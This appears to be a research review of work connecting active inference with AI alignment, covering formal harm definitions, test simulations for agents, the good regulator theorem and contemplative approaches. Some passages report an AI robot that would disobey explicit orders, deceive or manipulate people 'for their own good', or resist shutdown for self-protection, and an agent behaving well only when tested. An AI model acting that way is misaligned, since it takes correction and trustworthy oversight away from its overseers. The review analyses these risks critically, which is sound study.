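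People are harder to model than pool balls because they have models of their own. The AI would first infer what a person can see and what they have done. It would then assume that the person acts to minimise expected free energy, or some other objective, and work backwards to the beliefs and preferences that best explain those actions. Bayesian inference favours explanations that fit the evidence without unnecessary complexity. As a shortcut, the AI can assume that the person thinks as it does, but this fails when the two are very different, as a teacher and a beginner might be.

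Computational psychiatrists already do a simple version of this when they fit several models to a patient's choices and pick the one that best explains them. But they start with a list of candidate models, whereas the proposed AI would have to discover the model's structure itself. Da Costa and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has built such a system.

More data may not be enough either. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, we can't always separate people's beliefs from their values by watching their choices. The paper predicts that its AI would ask questions, because it would be motivated to reduce its uncertainty about people. That should help, as long as people know what they want and the wording of the question doesn't change the answer.

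The authors also need a definition of what is good for a person. They use one that is common in active inference:

$$\text{well-being} = \ln P(d), \qquad \text{harm} = -\ln P(d)$$

Here *d* is what the person experiences and *P* is the person's own model. Harm is therefore surprisal, and an AI is aligned with someone if it behaves as their model predicts.

Suppose an employee expects the boss to be rude on 90% of days and kind on 10%. If these forecasts make up the employee's model, a rude day has a harm of 0.11 and a kind day a harm of 2.30. By this measure, an AI designed to protect the employee should keep the boss rude. Defenders of active inference would reply that *P* describes what the employee wants as well as what they expect. But then the AI has to separate the two before it can use the definition, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve.

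### A mathematical version of Asimov's laws

Da Costa and his co-authors point out that a rock at rest does what people expect but isn't being helpful. To illustrate how a helpful AI would behave, they use the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, though they don't propose them as a practical solution. Under the first law, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must also obey orders unless doing so would break the first law, and protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two.

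Their version of the first law is a robot that cares only about another agent's harm, *H*. It scores each action *a* by

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(H|a)\,\|\,\tilde p(H)] + \mathbb{E}[-\ln p(o|H)]$$

and prefers low scores. The first term compares the harm the robot predicts with a preferred distribution, in which low harm is much more probable than high harm. The second penalises actions that would leave the robot unsure how the person is doing. The other two laws are supposed to follow through learning. Disobedience surprises people and so counts as harm, which teaches the robot to obey. The robot also learns to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

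However, the robot acts on its own estimate of harm. If its model of an elderly person includes pain and hunger but not loneliness, it may keep the person safe and fed but leave them alone. The paper says that the model of the other person needs careful optimisation, and relies on Bayesian model evidence for this. But a model scores well on this measure by predicting the person's behaviour, and it can do that while leaving out something that matters to them.

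The definition would have a problem even if the estimate were perfect. The robot could reduce "harm" by bringing a person the tea they expect, by persuading them not to expect any, or by making their life monotonous. The authors recognise part of this danger, noting that a benevolent agent might deceive or manipulate people for their own good.

The formula also has a flaw that comes from its divergence objective. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of a minor fall, and the robot can always tell whether someone has fallen. A plan that prevents every fall scores 0.11, while one that allows falls 10% of the time scores 0, so the robot chooses the second plan because its score is lower. Making the preferred distribution sharper reduces this effect, but it also removes the softness that made divergence objectives look safe to Millidge.

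The robot might also disobey people, because the paper says it would do what makes them better off even if they explicitly ordered otherwise. The paper concludes that developers should limit the robot's ability to intervene until it understands what is good for people better than humans do. The derivation of the third law raises a related worry, because alignment researchers use almost the same argument to explain why an AI with a goal might resist being shut down.

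When several people are involved, the robot needs a preferred joint distribution over their levels of harm. The paper suggests treating everyone equally and independently, but leaves the choice open as an ethical and social question.

They also consider alignment without any model of other minds. Gut bacteria, for example, are mostly aligned with the person they live in but presumably have no theory of that person's mind. The authors suggest that engineers might design agents that move their whole environment closer to a free-energy equilibrium, which they describe as a regime where interactions maximise each member's well-being. Equilibria don't generally do this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is much worse for both players than cooperation.

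### Who took the work further?

The known follow-ups come from active inference, complex systems and computer science rather than from other alignment groups. The most closely related is *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, by Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) at the University of Sydney, which cites the equilibria paper. They simulated two- and three-player games between active inference agents, each with separate beliefs about every other player, and found that the expected free energy of the group as a whole was not necessarily minimised when each agent minimised its own. The paper was published at a leading conference on multi-agent systems, so it reached an audience outside active inference.

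Hyland has continued to work with active inference researchers. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which he wrote with Albarracin and de Jager, applies free-energy equilibria to power in society. It notes that a game can have many equilibria, and that people may end up in one where a few control the rest to their detriment. This usefully corrects the idea that reaching equilibrium amounts to alignment. Hyland and Albarracin also presented a model of belief change at IWAI in 2025, in which people weigh evidence against how much they would like a belief to be true and how much effort it takes to change their minds. Simple simulations of the model reproduced confirmation bias and attitude polarisation.

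Computer scientists in France and Algeria took a different approach to a similar topic. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) study coalitions instead of individual policies. They give each coalition an energy, the free energy its members reach by optimising their beliefs together, and make coalitions with lower energy more probable. They also measure what a coalition achieves beyond its smaller parts. For example, if two agents are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, they attribute the extra 1 to the pair.

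They present their link between free energy and game theory as the first of its kind. Their comparison with earlier multi-agent research covers Friston's work and factorised active inference but omits *Free-Energy Equilibria*, which had connected free energy to Nash equilibria two years earlier.

Their main theorem is that minimising collective free energy leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof has a gap. It shows that a change by one agent can't improve the collective total, but it doesn't follow that the agent can't do much better for itself, as the proof assumes, when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting from mutual cooperation lowers the players' total payoff from 6 to 4 but raises the defector's from 3 to 4.

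Bouchaffra and colleagues also predict that an agent's influence on a group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise, because a very precise agent overreacts to noise. They report confirming this for neurons, fish and reinforcement learning agents, but all three tests were simulations of the same type of mathematical model, with 50, 30 and 5 agents, so they are not evidence about real neurons or fish. The model's settings also included parameters for overfitting, so the decline was probably built in. Exact calculations are impractical for large groups of different agents, since 50 agents can form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so the researchers made all the agents alike.

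*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) appeared a month later and extends the same framework. It makes each coalition's energy depend explicitly on precision and adds a theorem relating the group's free energy to the precision at which each agent has the most influence.

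## What did researchers of complex systems, agency and consciousness bring to AI safety?

In free-energy equilibria and the later theories of coalitions, the modeller starts by choosing the agents and what each one wants. A loosely connected group of researchers has worked on the prior question of what makes part of the world an agent and when an observer may say that it believes or wants something. Some were critics of the free energy principle, and others study consciousness and meditation. Several have since written about AI safety, though only Fernando Rosas has clearly made it his main subject.

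### Where does an agent end?

The free energy principle separates an agent from its environment with a Markov blanket, which consists of the agent's senses and actions at a given moment. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proposed a replacement. The co-authors included Martin Biehl, whose counterexamples had already cast doubt on Friston's account of Markov blankets, and Shamil Chandaria, who later co-wrote a paper on alignment.

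One of their objections is that the definition of a Markov blanket treats the inside and the outside symmetrically, so it can't show which variables are senses and which are actions. Another, which Nathaniel Virgo noticed first, concerns memory. A Markov blanket requires

$$I(M;E) \le I(M;S,A)$$

where *M* is the inside of the agent, *E* the environment, *S* the senses and *A* the actions. *I* is mutual information, which measures how many bits one thing tells you about another. Suppose someone puts their keys in one of two drawers, then sits down and closes their eyes. Their memory carries one bit about where the keys are, but their present sensations and movements carry none. The left side is then 1 and the right side 0 for that memory, so the senses and actions are not a Markov blanket. A definition of an agent that excludes people who remember where they left their keys is too strict.

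A causal blanket depends on predictions over time instead. Let *x* be the agent's history and *y* the environment's. Two histories of the agent count as the same if swapping one for the other never changes the prediction of what the environment will do next:

$$x \equiv x' \quad\text{if}\quad p(y_{t+1}\,|\,x,y)=p(y_{t+1}\,|\,x',y)\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } y_{t+1}$$

The agent's "action" is the group that its history belongs to. If the environment is a lamp, for example, a person's history may be grouped only by whether they have just pressed the switch, regardless of why. Grouping the environment's histories in the same way gives the agent's "senses".

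Rosas and colleagues prove that any two interacting processes have exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. Their proof doesn't need the steady-state assumption that had limited the free energy principle. But because any two interacting parts of the world have a causal blanket, having one doesn't make something an agent. Rosas and colleagues therefore also measure the information the blanket leaves out, which is what the two parts will share at the next moment that their histories don't account for.

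Suppose a hidden coin toss turns two lamps on or off together every second. Neither lamp's past helps predict the other's next state, so the causal blanket is empty, even though the lamps share one bit of information each second. Describing one lamp as perceiving and acting on the other would be a mistake.

"Causal blankets: Theory and algorithmic framework" acknowledges that its theory has no explicit link to probabilistic inference. That link is much of the free energy principle's appeal, since it is supposed to explain why something with a boundary behaves as if it had beliefs. Causal blankets define the boundary better for many systems, but they don't replace that explanation.

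### Test worlds that an AI can't tell apart

Causal blankets come from computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science whose central technique is to group together histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. Rosas took this technique into AI safety, and MATS describes his work with PIBBSS as connecting it to reinforcement learning. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses it to design simulated worlds where people could test AI agents before releasing them.

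Accurate simulations need a lot of computing power, which limits how many tests people can run. But an agent sees only what happens after it acts, like the brain in a vat in the philosophers' thought experiment, which gets its sensations from a computer. If the same actions always lead to the same probabilities of outcomes in two simulations, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is, so testers can choose whichever suits their purpose.

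A simulation can save computation by merging hidden states that behave identically. A simulated warehouse doesn't need a roof colour if the robot can't see the roof and its colour affects nothing else. But merging doesn't always give the smallest possible simulation. Suppose a room has two lamps and four hidden states, in which neither lamp works, only the first works, only the second works, or both work. The agent can try one lamp before the simulation resets. No two states behave alike, so none can be merged. Yet for either lamp, the chance of lighting in the "both" state equals the chance in "first only" plus the chance in "second only" minus the chance in "neither". The simulation can therefore drop the "both" state and calculate its results from the other three, using weights of 1, 1 and −1.

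With negative weights like these, testers can always shrink a finite simulation to the minimum number of states, but the most efficient simulation may be impossible to interpret. Nobody can sample a state with a probability of −1, so testers can calculate how likely each outcome is but can't follow the simulated world from one state to the next to see why something happened.

Another purpose is to find out what an agent could learn. Testers group together the agent's possible histories of actions and outcomes that give the same predictions whatever the agent does next. The paper proves that the resulting model, called an epsilon-transducer, is the smallest that contains only information from the past, and that every other such model reduces to it. Researchers could then look for this structure inside a trained agent. The paper notes that others had reached the same construction, including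 reinforcement learning researchers and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment.

Testers may also want to run a simulation backwards from a bad outcome to find where things started to go wrong. Suppose a simulated robot has broken a vase, either by dropping it or by knocking it off a table. Which is more likely depends on what the robot did earlier, such as whether it picked up the vase. A simulation can step backwards properly only if the latest action and the present state provide all the relevant information about the previous state:

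$$p(s_t\,|\,s_{t+1},a_{0:T}) = p(s_t\,|\,s_{t+1},a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state of the simulation, *a* is an action, and $a_{0:T}$ is the whole sequence of actions. The vase simulation fails this test, though a more detailed one that recorded how the vase broke might pass. Simulations with no memory always pass. When a simulation fails, testers can still use the complete record to infer earlier states, but those inferences may not themselves work as a simulation.

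The theorems assume that the original simulation responds to every action as the real world would. In practice it will be an approximation, and an agent that notices the difference might behave well only during the test. So the theorems show what designers can safely leave out, but making the rest realistic is a separate problem. Active inference contributes little here. The paper cites work on how agents know the world through their senses, but its proofs come from computational mechanics, control theory and reinforcement learning.

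### Can an agent keep its beliefs separate from its goals?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Rosas turned from test worlds to the agents inside them and asked where beliefs and desires come from. His answer builds on the separation principle, a name for several older results in control theory and reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is a rule for choosing its next action based on everything the agent has observed and done. Under certain conditions, the best policy can be split into two modules. One estimates the state of the world without using the goal, and the other uses this estimate to choose an action.

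The simplest case is a system that changes in proportion to its state and the agent's actions, with bell-curve noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* the action and *y* the measurement, while *w* and *v* are noise. *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices. If the cost grows with the square of the state and the square of the action, the best action is

$$u_t=-K_t\hat x_t$$

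where $\hat x_t$ is the average of the states the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The matrix $K_t$ is the one an engineer would use if the state were directly visible. One team could therefore design the estimator and another the controller without talking to each other. If the goal changed, only the second team would have to start again.

In most other problems, an average is not enough. If a robot assigns equal probability to the exit being on its left or its right, its average estimate is straight ahead, where there may be a wall. It needs the full probability distribution over possible states, called its belief. The best policy can still have two modules, but the second must now plan for how each action will change both the robot's belief and the world.

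A robot that plans in this way needs no added reward for information. Like Hyland's agent in the T-maze, it looks for a clue whenever it expects that to increase its total reward. This weakens the case for expected free energy in agents that can plan perfectly. For agents that can't look far enough ahead, a separate reward for exploring may still be a useful shortcut.

In a reply to a reader, Rosas stressed that the principle doesn't presuppose beliefs, which appear as the natural link between the two modules. But it does presuppose desires, because the problem includes a reward from the start. The principle therefore explains why an agent's desires can be separate from its beliefs, but not why the agent has desires.

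It also shows how someone could build an optimal agent, but training may build one differently. A network can turn its history directly into actions without computing a belief. Another reader pointed out that estimating the full state of the world is wasteful, and Rosas agreed that a more efficient agent would track only what matters for its task. Interpretability researchers who look for beliefs inside a capable network may therefore find only a partial picture of the world. Even that could be useful, since what a system represents is a clue to its goal.

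The split can fail when an agent has limited memory or computing power. Suppose a robot can remember either whether the door is open or whether the charger works, but not both. It should remember the door's state if its goal is to leave and the charger's if its goal is to recharge, so a module without access to the goal can't reliably select what to store. An agent with an inaccurate model has a similar problem, because the least harmful error depends on its goal. The split can also fail when other agents react to the agent's policy, because the first module then has no fixed world to estimate.

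All three conditions apply to people and to current AI systems. They are relevant to the complaint that active inference mixes beliefs with goals, as when the temperature-seeking agent's goal distorted its estimate of the temperature. An ideal agent has no reason to mix the two, but a limited one might, so some mixing may be a sensible way to save resources. An engineer who wants to check what a system believes would still have good reason to keep its beliefs and goals separate.

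### When does a thermostat have beliefs?

If training doesn't produce separate modules, observers have to attribute beliefs and goals to the system as a whole. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci work out when such an attribution is consistent.

Virgo and his co-authors start from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. The proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, as the mathematician John Baez and the alignment researcher John Wentworth had noted in blog posts. Researchers in artificial life had also built many simple agents that did their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo and his co-authors defend the claim by redefining what it means to have a model.

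An observer first chooses a "good set" *G*, which contains every combination of agent state *x* and environment state *y* that counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then define

$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\},\qquad \phi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in G\}$$

The first is the set of environment states that the agent "believes" are possible when it is in state *x*. The second is the set that would satisfy its goal.

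A room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, its temperature goes to 21, 20, 19, 20, and so on. An observer decides that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees.

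| State of the thermostat | Temperatures it "believes" possible | Temperatures that satisfy its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |
| Heater off | 20 or 21 | 19, 20 or 21 |

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would, in that an agent may forget details but may not rule out anything its evidence leaves open. For example, when the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 19 or 20, so a minute later it should be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off and the thermostat's belief becomes "20 or 21", which is less precise than the evidence allows but includes the truth.

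The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. Unlike the 1970 claim, it covers every good regulator, but it also allows the model to be trivial. Virgo and his co-authors give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes and there is little point in talking about that belief. A detective's beliefs change with every clue, so attributing a model to the detective explains much more. They don't yet have a way to measure this difference.

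The beliefs and goals depend partly on the observer. The same thermostat also keeps the room between 15 and 25 degrees, and below 100, so its behaviour doesn't identify a single goal. It does rule out some goals, such as keeping the room at exactly 20 degrees, because the temperature never stays there. Alignment researchers who want to know what an AI is really trying to do could eliminate some answers this way, but couldn't choose among the rest.

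Beliefs can also be wrong outside the environment the observer worked them out for. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 10 degrees, the heater comes on and the thermostat "believes" the temperature is 19 or 20.

Virgo and colleagues developed the theorem partly while trying to remove approximations and technical assumptions from a 2019 version of the free energy principle. In that version, too, an agent's internal states correspond to beliefs about what is outside it, but the researchers don't know whether the two results are precisely connected. Their theorem doesn't require a steady state, but it covers only systems that change in discrete steps without randomness, and it describes beliefs about what is possible, not about how probable it is.

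### Who moved, and whose results moved without them?

The idea that an observer attributes beliefs to a system draws heavily on Simon McGregor's research on "as-if" agency, which aims to formalise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's views on when it is useful to treat something as having beliefs and desires. McGregor also supervised Baltieri's 2014 master's dissertation on the free energy principle and, with Baltieri and Christopher Buckley, wrote a 2015 preprint on a minimal active inference agent.

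Baltieri has come closest to moving from active inference to AI safety, though he hasn't clearly made safety his main problem. After a PhD at Sussex on active inference, he joined Araya, a company in Tokyo, in 2021. According to his CV, he spoke at the Japan AI Alignment Conference in March 2023 and at two meetings in Oxford that October, one on active inference and alignment and the other on agent foundations. He later co-wrote *AI in a vat*. But his CV describes his main work at Araya from October 2022 as the mathematics of decision making and of how agents interact with their environments.

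There is no good evidence that Biehl, Virgo or McGregor has moved into AI safety. The good regulator paper is written for artificial life researchers, and its discussion doesn't mention AI safety. Grants from the John Templeton Foundation supported Virgo's and Biehl's work on it. Their results have reached safety research mainly through other people. *AI in a vat*, for example, cites their work on turning a model of hidden states into one that an agent can keep up to date from its observations. Wentworth's post on Conant and Ashby is a small example of safety research influencing their work.

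### Could an AI learn values as a child does?

In *Dream of Being* (2022), Adam Safron and colleagues combine active inference with ideas from developmental psychology. They suggest that an AI could acquire values through social and emotional learning. The idea is appealing because most children come to share many human values without their parents writing down a complete list.

But the comparison leaves out that babies respond to faces and voices before anyone teaches them to, and that these responses make later teaching possible. Steven Byrnes similarly argued, against Millidge's theory of empathy, that lasting concern for others needs a specific evolved mechanism. In active inference, such a mechanism would probably be a set of fixed priors, and designers would have to work out which ones to include. Children are also too weak to do much damage while they learn, which may not be true of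 an advanced AI.

One of Safron's co-authors, Nicholas Hay, already had a record in AI safety. According to The Org's *Nick Hay* profile, he did a PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell on how an agent can learn to control its own computations, for example by deciding how long to think before acting. The profile also lists an interest in how cognitive science could help people develop AI safely. Hay was also connected with Encultured AI, whose co-founder studies the large-scale risks of advanced AI, according to MATS's *Andrew Critch* profile.

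Hay also wrote "The Stamp Collecting Device", an early parable about AI risk, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes in its biography of him. A stamp collector builds a machine that outputs whatever sequence will lead to the most stamps. Nothing in its design makes it stop at a reasonable number or ask what its owner really wanted, so it fills the world with stamps. In Millidge's terms, the machine is a pure direct optimiser. The biography lists a master's as Hay's highest degree, so he seems to have written the parable before finishing his PhD, and he did not first learn about the alignment problem through active inference.

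### From a theory of consciousness to contemplative AI

Ruben Laukkonen and Chandaria came to alignment from research on meditation and consciousness. In 2024 they and Friston proposed an active inference theory of consciousness. Their theory adds a global model to the layers of ordinary predictive coding. This model tracks how the layers interact, how far to trust each one and how much weight to give to different prediction errors, and its output feeds back into those layers. They call this "epistemic depth" and suggest that it may underlie people's sense of knowing that they know something.

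In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues apply this theory to AI. They hope that a system able to examine and revise all its own inferences would notice if one part became committed to a narrow goal. They combine this idea with four principles, drawn mainly from Buddhism, and suggest how active inference could express each one.

| Principle | What the contemplative tradition contributes | What active inference contributes |
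|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Continuous, non-judgemental awareness of one's own mind | A higher level that monitors attention and redirects it |
| Emptiness | Treating goals and beliefs as approximations that depend on context | Lower precision on the most important goals |
| Non-duality | Giving up a strict boundary between self and others | A weaker prior belief that the agent is separate from its surroundings |
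| Boundless care | Concern for the flourishing of all beings | Other beings' welfare among the variables the agent tries to regulate |

The paper takes its aims from the traditions and uses active inference to write them as settings in a model. It describes active inference as a way to explain its ideas and doesn't claim that an aligned AI has to be built on it. The paper also suggests adding the principles to the written constitution that some developers use to train language models, or rewarding a model for following them in its reasoning.

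Giving a goal lower precision, and so less weight, makes an AI more responsive to feedback, which is what Laukkonen and his co-authors want. Suppose an AI aims to finish a project in 10 days, while feedback from its users suggests 30. It settles on 12 days if it gives the goal nine times as much weight as the feedback, and on 20 if it weights them equally.

But the same setting would also loosen good goals. An AI that holds "don't hurt anyone" lightly is easier to talk into an exception. The approach relies on boundless care to keep a flexible AI benevolent, so care has to stay firm while other goals loosen. That makes care a fixed prior, and someone has to specify what it means to care for all beings when their interests conflict, which is close to the problem the approach was supposed to avoid.

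Their model of mindfulness has a similar difficulty. It has three levels, for perceiving, directing attention and being aware of where attention is. Each upper level controls the confidence assigned to observations at the level below. This could help an AI notice that it had become fixated on something. But to detect a harmful goal, the top level has to recognise it as harmful, and training that distorts the lower levels might distort the top one too.

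Some of the practical suggestions do not require active inference. One is to train a language model so that its internal activity is similar when it processes text about itself and text about others. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this training reduced deception. The method is similar to Millidge's idea that overlapping representations of self and others could support empathy.

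Neither Laukkonen nor Chandaria changed careers to do this work. Laukkonen wrote the paper while at a university health faculty in Australia, and Chandaria while at research centres for human flourishing, psychedelics and philosophy in Britain. Adam Elwood, the only author with a post at an AI company, took part in a personal capacity. A foundation bearing Chandaria's name had earlier supported Rosas's work on causal blankets.

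A pilot experiment tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests meant to elicit harmful answers. It compared the unmodified prompts, as a baseline, with six versions that asked the model to reflect on emptiness, relaxing its prior assumptions, non-duality, mindfulness, boundless care, or a combination of these principles. Another language model scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the six versions scored significantly better than the baseline (p < 0.05). The combined version did well across the different kinds of harm, with especially notable gains on self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech.

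A statistically significant improvement can still be small. In a simple test on 100 pairs of scores, an average gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough. A bigger problem is that the contemplative prompts gave the model extra instructions to think about its answer, while the baseline gave it none, so a plain request to consider who might get hurt could have worked just as well. The language model that did the scoring may also have favoured answers that sounded compassionate. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare the contemplative prompts with secular ones of the same length, and have people score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Even if the contemplative prompts clearly did better, that would not support the theory of consciousness, because the experiment changed only GPT-4o's instructions, not its architecture.

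## Did the moves bring the two communities closer, or did people leave one for the other?

Laukkonen and Chandaria's next paper on alignment had much wider backing from the AI industry. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that developers should design AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm. Nine of its 16 authors, including Chandaria, list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Rosas is also an author.

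However, the abstract and introduction never mention active inference, which Laukkonen's 2025 paper had used to express its four principles. People from two fields can start working together without their theories coming into contact. Four questions help to tell what sort of contact a move produced:

- Does the person still publish with people in both fields?
- Do others follow the person, or collaborate across the same gap?
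- Do shared meetings and institutions last?
- Do people with no tie to the old field use what the person brought?

If a researcher has connected two fields, there should be joint papers, recurring meetings and other people moving between the fields. A researcher who left one field for the other may have none of these, but their new colleagues may still use their ideas. That use is therefore good evidence of influence but weak evidence that the two fields are still in contact.

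### Millidge's two sets of co-authors

Millidge made the clearest move from active inference into a full-time alignment job, so his publications are a good place to look for a lasting connection. His CV and publication list together contain 15 co-written papers on active inference and three on alignment, the interpretability studies from Conjecture. The 15 are all the co-written papers whose titles name active inference or free energy, plus three on the same theory under other names (Bayesian mechanics, ecosystems of intelligence and collective animal behaviour). Neither count includes predictive coding papers.

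He had 42 co-authors on his active inference papers and ten on his alignment papers. None of the ten co-wrote any of his other papers, on active inference or any other subject.

Millidge did the interpretability research at a company with its own staff, and co-author lists mostly reflect who someone works with, so a change in co-authors is unsurprising. Still, the lack of overlap suggests that he didn't bring his former collaborators into alignment research with him.

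Several papers with his old colleagues appeared after he joined Conjecture in September 2022, but at least some of that work started earlier:

| Paper | First listed | Earlier colleagues | When the work probably began |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing ecosystems of intelligence* | 2022 | Friston, Buckley, Tschantz and others | While he worked at VERSES, whose co-founder is an author |
| Reply to comments on the 2021 critique of the free energy principle | 2023 | Aguilera, Buckley, Tschantz | It continues the 2021 paper |
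| *Collective Behaviour from Surprise Minimization* | 2023 | Friston, Heins, Da Costa and others | April 2020 |
| *Exploring Action-Centric Representations* | 2023 | Buckley | Unknown |
| *Natural Induction* | 2024 | Buckley, Tschantz | Unknown |

Only the last two could be new collaborations, and neither title names active inference.

After that, the joint papers stop. None of the 18 papers Millidge lists for 2025 and 2026 has a co-author from either group. One possible remaining link is Jonas Mago, who co-wrote two of the 2026 papers, both about models trained on brain recordings. According to the Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), someone of the same name joined Heins and others in a livestream about a new version of pymdp. Even if this is the same person, the link is between active inference and a company that builds models, and does not involve alignment.

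There is no public sign that anyone followed Millidge from active inference into alignment. Apollo Research, which he helped to found, has lasted, but it tests AI models and doesn't bring the two fields together. However, alignment researchers with no tie to active inference took up both his distinction between direct and amortised optimisation and the work on sparse autoencoders.

Some of Millidge's 42 active inference co-authors later worked on alignment too. Friston, Da Costa and Heins wrote papers with members of Kulveit's group, though Millidge was not a co-author on any of them. Mahault Albarracin, a researcher at VERSES, has started her own alignment project. All four were still presenting work on active inference in 2025, so they had not left the field for alignment.

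### Kulveit, Rosas and the contemplative researchers

| Person | Publishes with both fields | Others follow or collaborate | Shared institutions last | Outsiders use the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millidge | No sign since 2024 | Not in alignment | No shared institution | Yes |
| Kulveit | Yes, in 2024 | Yes | His group has; its joint events are unclear | Yes, mostly on forums |
| Rosas | Partly | Yes | PIBBSS has | Too early to tell |
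| Laukkonen and Chandaria | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Kulveit has the best record of bringing the two fields together, though most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024. He wrote *Free-Energy Equilibria* with Da Costa and Heins, but the main papers from his group since then, on gradual disempowerment and introspection, don't depend on active inference.

Kulveit's colleague Gavenčiak also wrote the paper on aligned AI with Friston and Da Costa, without Kulveit. This is a better sign that the two communities moved closer than another paper by Kulveit would be, because contact that depends on one person ends when that person changes subject. Researchers in Sydney then built on the equilibria paper, but they came from complex systems research, not alignment.

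Rosas is harder to classify because he came from a neighbouring field. He wrote *AI in a vat* with Baltieri, who has a PhD in active inference, and *Positive Alignment* with researchers at AI companies. These papers connect safety research with complexity science more than with active inference. Rosas, Laukkonen and Chandaria are also affiliated with an Oxford programme on "flourishing intelligence", which could give the group a lasting base.

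*Positive Alignment* takes its main image from dynamical systems theory. It describes a landscape in which valleys stand for stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. Safety rules are like hills that keep a system out of the bad valleys, such as manipulation or flattery. A system that avoids all of them can still end up on the broad ground in between, where it does no harm but little good. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to create good valleys as well, which they suggest would draw a model away from flattering its users before anyone had to deal with flattery as a separate problem.

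Their support for this is mainly an analogy to psychology, where methods designed to improve wellbeing can also reduce psychiatric symptoms. It would take empirical evidence to show whether the same is true of language models.

An active inference researcher could easily put the picture in active inference terms, since a fixed prior also gives a system a state to return to. But the argument works equally well without those terms, as does Kulveit's in his paper on gradual disempowerment. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, though they suggest that researchers can gain influence in alignment without making their old theory more influential there.

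### Private meetings and public ones

On AXRP in 2024, Kulveit said that his group, ACS, sometimes ran events for people working between active inference and alignment, and that there was a private Slack chat group for them. No public list of members or results seems to exist. Baltieri's CV confirms that a meeting on the two subjects took place in Oxford in October 2023, but not who organised it. Because the Slack group is private, outsiders can't tell whether it stayed active.

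The record is much clearer for PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. Nora Ammann worked half-time as research manager at ACS while she was building up PIBBSS. She later gave PIBBSS more of her time and stayed on as an affiliate of Kulveit's group. Kulveit described ACS as a place for long-term jobs, whereas most PIBBSS fellows spend a few months on a project and then move elsewhere.

The PIBBSS fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022 and has continued since. PIBBSS also began hosting full-time researchers in January 2024, and it advertised its first winter fellowship in 2026. Kulveit has been a mentor, and former fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apart Research.

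The PIBBSS fellowship moves people in one direction. Its fellows come from fields such as neuroscience, physics and evolutionary biology, and its mentors come from alignment. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS counts helping several researchers move into AI safety as a key success. A two-way fellowship would also send alignment researchers to a neuroscience laboratory for three months. Active inference is also only a small part of what PIBBSS covers, so the program's survival doesn't prove that the connection between active inference and alignment has survived.

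One recent fellow, Pang, did bring the free energy principle along. Pang's *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning* describes using it to compare deep learning systems with human brains, in the hope of understanding human properties that people would want in an AI, such as honesty and corrigibility. ARIA, the British agency that also funds Rosas, paid for part of the project. Pang finished that part and based a 2026 PIBBSS fellowship on its questions.

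Two one-off meetings had much less lasting effect. In September 2024, the Topos Institute held *ACT2Infer*, a Berkeley workshop on active inference and category theory (the mathematics of how structures relate to each other). Of the ten participants, Daphne Demekas and Toby Smithe had written papers with Millidge. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, funded the workshop.

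The meeting's stated aim was to clarify the principles of active inference. Discussions extended to governance and identity, but the Topos Institute's account of the meeting does not mention alignment. The listed results are recordings of five-minute talks that participants gave at the end. The meeting brought together active inference and mathematics, and it is at most weak evidence of contact with alignment.

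Sheffield Hallam University's *The first Hallam Winter Seminar on Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers and students from universities and companies across Yorkshire met in Sheffield on 20 January 2026 to discuss "The Active Inference Pathway to Alignment". The speakers came from Canada, Oxford and London, but the report doesn't name them. It describes alignment as mutual inference, in which people and an AI each have to work out what the other believes and wants. On this view, misalignment can result from missing information or a misleading model on either side.

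The day ended with a panel discussion, and Sheffield Hallam University did not announce a joint project or paper. The seminar was the first in a series on intelligence in general, so later ones may not cover either field.

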